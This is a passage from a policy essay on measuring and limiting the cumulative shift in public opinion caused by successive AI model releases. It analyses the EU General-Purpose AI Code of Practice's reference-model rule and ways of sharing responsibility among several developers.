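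A model can also produce a negative step while arguing the same way as its predecessor. If an argument's effect on opinion fades soon after people stop hearing it, a weaker lean is enough to bring the total down. Candidate two might be a repaired version of a model that had become too one-sided, and the limit per release would block the repair. A sensible rule would make an exception for removing a known fault or going back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

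If people keep their new opinions, removing the lean leaves the total at 2.7, and only persuasion in the opposite direction can lower it. The incentive to steer users back is therefore strongest when effects last, which is also when cumulative drift is most likely to be large.

This incentive would be weaker if the total triggered an investigation instead of limiting releases. When the total passes three points, the developer would have to find out which models and topics caused the shift, and whether the models' claims were accurate and covered both sides. If the cause was an unintended slant, the developer would remove it, but if people had learned something true, it would leave their opinions alone and publish the explanation. The EU's rules for AI developers already use some tests in a similar way. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) notes that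 the rules require more extensive evaluations depending on the results of "lighter-touch" ones.

A company could treat the investigation as paperwork. Once the total rises above three points, it may also stay there, so every later release would trigger another investigation. To avoid this, the rule could set the next trigger at six points, still counting from the original anchor. A developer would have some reason to steer users' opinions back to avoid an investigation, but less than if its next release depended on doing so.

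A rule could also prohibit a method of influencing opinion. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests that developers avoid training or prompting a model to influence users' opinions secretly. Secretly steering people back would break that rule regardless of its effect on the total drift. Enforcing the rule would require access to training data and system prompts, because no one can tell from a model's answers alone whether the developer intended their slant.

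A firm limit on each release and a trigger on the total seem to work best together. A hard limit on the total would give the developer a reason to manipulate people, but blocking a single unusually large shift gives it little reason to do so.

### The EU's reference-model rule

The European Union has a rule on chains of comparisons, although it was not designed for opinion. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out how companies can meet these duties. The Code is voluntary, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).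 xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

A company that signs this chapter must carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process.

Some duties are lighter for a "similarly safe or safer model", which a company identifies by comparing it with a "safe reference model". For a risk where the new model qualifies, the company doesn't have to use independent outside evaluators before release or give outside researchers free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly update of its report to the EU's AI Office.

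*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, illustrates the rule's purpose with a company that might train three Claude models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, at the same time. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it can concentrate most of its work on Opus. No ratchet can develop here, because the company is comparing the two weaker models with the most capable one. Successive releases are different, because the new model is usually stronger than the one before it.

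A safe reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025, or have passed the full assessment, with a report sent to the AI Office. The company must also know enough about the model's design and behaviour, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model qualifies as similarly safe if it meets three conditions:

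- The company foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
- It scores no higher than the reference on quick benchmark tests, within a negligible margin of error. The version of the chapter in *AI Act Documents* specifies that these must test both general capabilities and those specific to the risk.
- No other known difference could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially.

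The company must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error. This makes it harder to pass a model based on a small, noisy test.

### Models A, B and C

Suppose model A completes the full assessment and scores 60 on a persuasion benchmark. Model B scores 61. The company considers one point negligible, so it counts B as similarly safe and releases it without outside evaluation of its persuasion risk. The company then develops model C, which scores 62. If the baseline is the previous model, the company would compare C with B, find another one-point difference and give C the lighter treatment too.

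Under the Code, B does not become a reference model by passing a comparison with A. Because B came out after July 2025, it would qualify only if it had completed the full assessment, and the company skipped parts of that. The company therefore cannot use B as the reference for C. It has to compare C with A, which C exceeds by two points, or assess C in full. If A later loses its status as a safe reference model, the company has six months to find another reference for B or complete everything it skipped.

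That is the most natural reading, but no clause expressly rules B out. The Code requires a full assessment of every model before release, and a company could argue that B's assessment, in the reduced form the Code allows, counts as one. METR's example of the safety framework that companies must produce under the Code repeats the conditions for a reference model without settling this point. Samwald and his co-authors ask for the text to be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. This favours the stricter reading, since otherwise a company could use one complete assessment to justify releasing a long series of models.

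### What the Code still allows

Companies may disregard minor increases in capability that, in their own judgement, cause no material increase in risk. While A remains the reference, small increases can't build up unnoticed, because the company compares every later model with A. But if C completes the full assessment with an acceptable result, C can become the new reference, and model D may then be slightly more persuasive than C.

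This would be a ratchet if the company only had to show that C was about as safe as A. In a full assessment, it has to show that C's risks are acceptable by criteria it has already defined. For manipulation, these criteria must include measurable tiers of capability, which work somewhat like a fixed anchor because they don't move when a new model comes out. But the company writes the tiers and can revise them, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. A company whose model reaches the top tier therefore has to add a higher one.

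Older models can serve as references without a full assessment. GPT-4o was on the market before July 2025, including the March 2025 version that was so persuasive in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. If OpenAI had no other reason to consider that risk unacceptable, it could use this version as the reference for an equally persuasive new model.

The Code also requires companies to judge each model's risks separately. A company must decide whether "overall" systemic risk is acceptable, but "overall" covers the different risks from one model, not one risk across a series of models.

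Updates to a single model are a partial exception. The November version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes Commission guidelines that treat everything a company develops from one large pre-training run, the long first phase of training, as the same model. Five small updates should then count together, but the count starts again when the company trains a new model from scratch.

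For opinion, the definition of the risk leaves a bigger gap than any of these. The Code defines harmful manipulation as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. Secretly instructing a chatbot to argue for a policy could fit that definition if the chatbot had enough users. But an unplanned slant in answers about history or taxes is hard to call strategic, and it isn't aimed at anyone.

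Companies must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include risks to democratic processes. A company could list cumulative drift on that basis, or leave it out because a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can have a political slant. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes a dispute during the negotiations over whether to concentrate on extreme risks or give equal weight to others, such as risks to fundamental rights. The final categories mostly cover extreme risks. The paper notes that harmful manipulation overlaps with the systemic risks in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, so some of this influence may fall under that law.

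Even deliberate manipulation is hard to turn into a measurable tier. METR's August 2025 draft defined one tier for cyberattacks as solving, half the time, problems that would take a typical expert eight hours, but it left the tier for harmful manipulation blank for developers to fill in.

The Commission's page mentioned no revision of the Code in September 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and signatories can choose whether to sign an updated version. Meanwhile, a taskforce of signatories discusses how to apply the existing text. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that its third meeting covered harmful manipulation and forecasts of when future models might reach higher levels of risk. At the fourth, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained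 how data on the use of released models can support risk assessments, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Such data would also help researchers estimate drift.

### Several developers, one total

People use chatbots from several companies, so a population's cumulative drift has several causes. Suppose each person in a country uses a model from exactly one of three developers, and nobody passes its arguments on to others. Each developer's contribution to the total drift is then its share of the population multiplied by the shift among its users.

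| Developer | Share of population | Shift among its users | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 60 percent | 2 points | 1.2 points |
| Medium | 30 percent | 4 points | 1.2 points |
| Small | 10 percent | 8 points | 0.8 points |

The total is 3.2 points. If the limit for the whole population is 3 points, at least one developer has to reduce its models' effect, and it isn't obvious which one. The small developer's models have the strongest effect on each user but contribute least to the total.

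A separate limit for each developer could solve this problem if it capped the shift among that developer's own users. If no developer moved its users by more than three points, the population average couldn't move by more than three. A three-point limit on each developer's contribution to the population average would be much weaker, because three developers could move it nine points together. But even a limit on the shift among each developer's users fails when people use several chatbots, since someone might move three points after using one and another three after using the next.

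A shared limit avoids this, but it is unclear whether the latest release should be restricted because of earlier ones. Suppose the small developer enters the market last, when the total is 2.4 points, and its model takes the total over the three-point limit. Blocking that model is practical because it is the only one not yet in service, but it is hard to defend as fair. Removing either the large or the medium developer's contribution would also bring the total under the limit, to 2.0 points, so the small developer is no more responsible for the excess than the others. A rule that always blocked the newcomer would protect established companies and encourage them to use up the allowance before anyone else could.

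The developers could instead share the reduction. If each cut its contribution by about 6 percent, the total would fall to three. The three developers would have to change models already in service and agree on how to measure those models' effects.

The objection is much weaker for a series of models from one company. A company that wants to release its fourth model also chose to release the first three and earned money from them, so it is reasonable for those choices to limit what it can do next.

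Some developers' safety frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which apply when a company may want to advance its models because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe one. CADE reports that at the July 2026 meeting, the AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't easily excuse shifting opinion by half a point on the grounds that its competitors had already shifted it by five, though it wouldn't be responsible for their shift.

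Someone would also have to keep the shared record, and no developer has access to all of its competitors' results. The AI Office is better placed because it receives reports from every signatory with a model in the highest-risk category. It could add up the models' effects on opinion if the companies measured them with the same questions, in the same populations and over the same periods, but the Code doesn't require this. Meta and DeepSeek are also not on the Commission's list of signatories. A shared record, and any formula for dividing responsibility between developers, would therefore extend the Code.
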